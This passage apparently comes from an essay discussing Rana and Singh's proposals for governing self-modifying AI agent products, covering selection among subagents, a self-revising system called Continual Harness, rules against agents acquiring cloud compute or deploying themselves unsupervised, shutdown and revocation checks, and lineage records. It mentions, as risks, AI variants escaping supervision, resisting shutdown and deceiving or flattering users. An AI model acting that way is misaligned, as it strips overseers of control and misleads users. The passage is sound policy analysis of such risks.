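A simple checklist would therefore classify too many products as evolvable. How the properties connect probably matters more. If an agent deletes all its subagents' writing after each task, they can't pass anything on, however many it creates. But if it gives the notes of its most successful subagents to new ones, selection has begun within the product.

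Rana and Singh cite a system close to this, Continual Harness, whose agent revises its own prompt, subagents, skills and memory while it runs. In such a product, components could change between releases without the developer deciding to change them. Whether they became more cooperative would depend on whether the system scored the whole task or each subagent separately.

Rana and Singh propose thresholds that are mostly yes-or-no rules rather than numbers. Agents may not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers must be able to revoke every variant and show that each one shuts down in unfamiliar conditions. Inspectors could check compliance with most of these rules. The rules target feral AI, so they would do little for the user of a fully supervised chatbot that flatters too much.

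Their proposal for lineage records could help with both problems. It would require developers of high-impact agents to record where each version's prompts, memories, tools and model changes came from. If developers also recorded how widely each version spread, researchers could calculate the two terms of the Price equation for real products. With measures of deception or user benefit for each version, researchers could also check whether the variants that spread were those that served people best.
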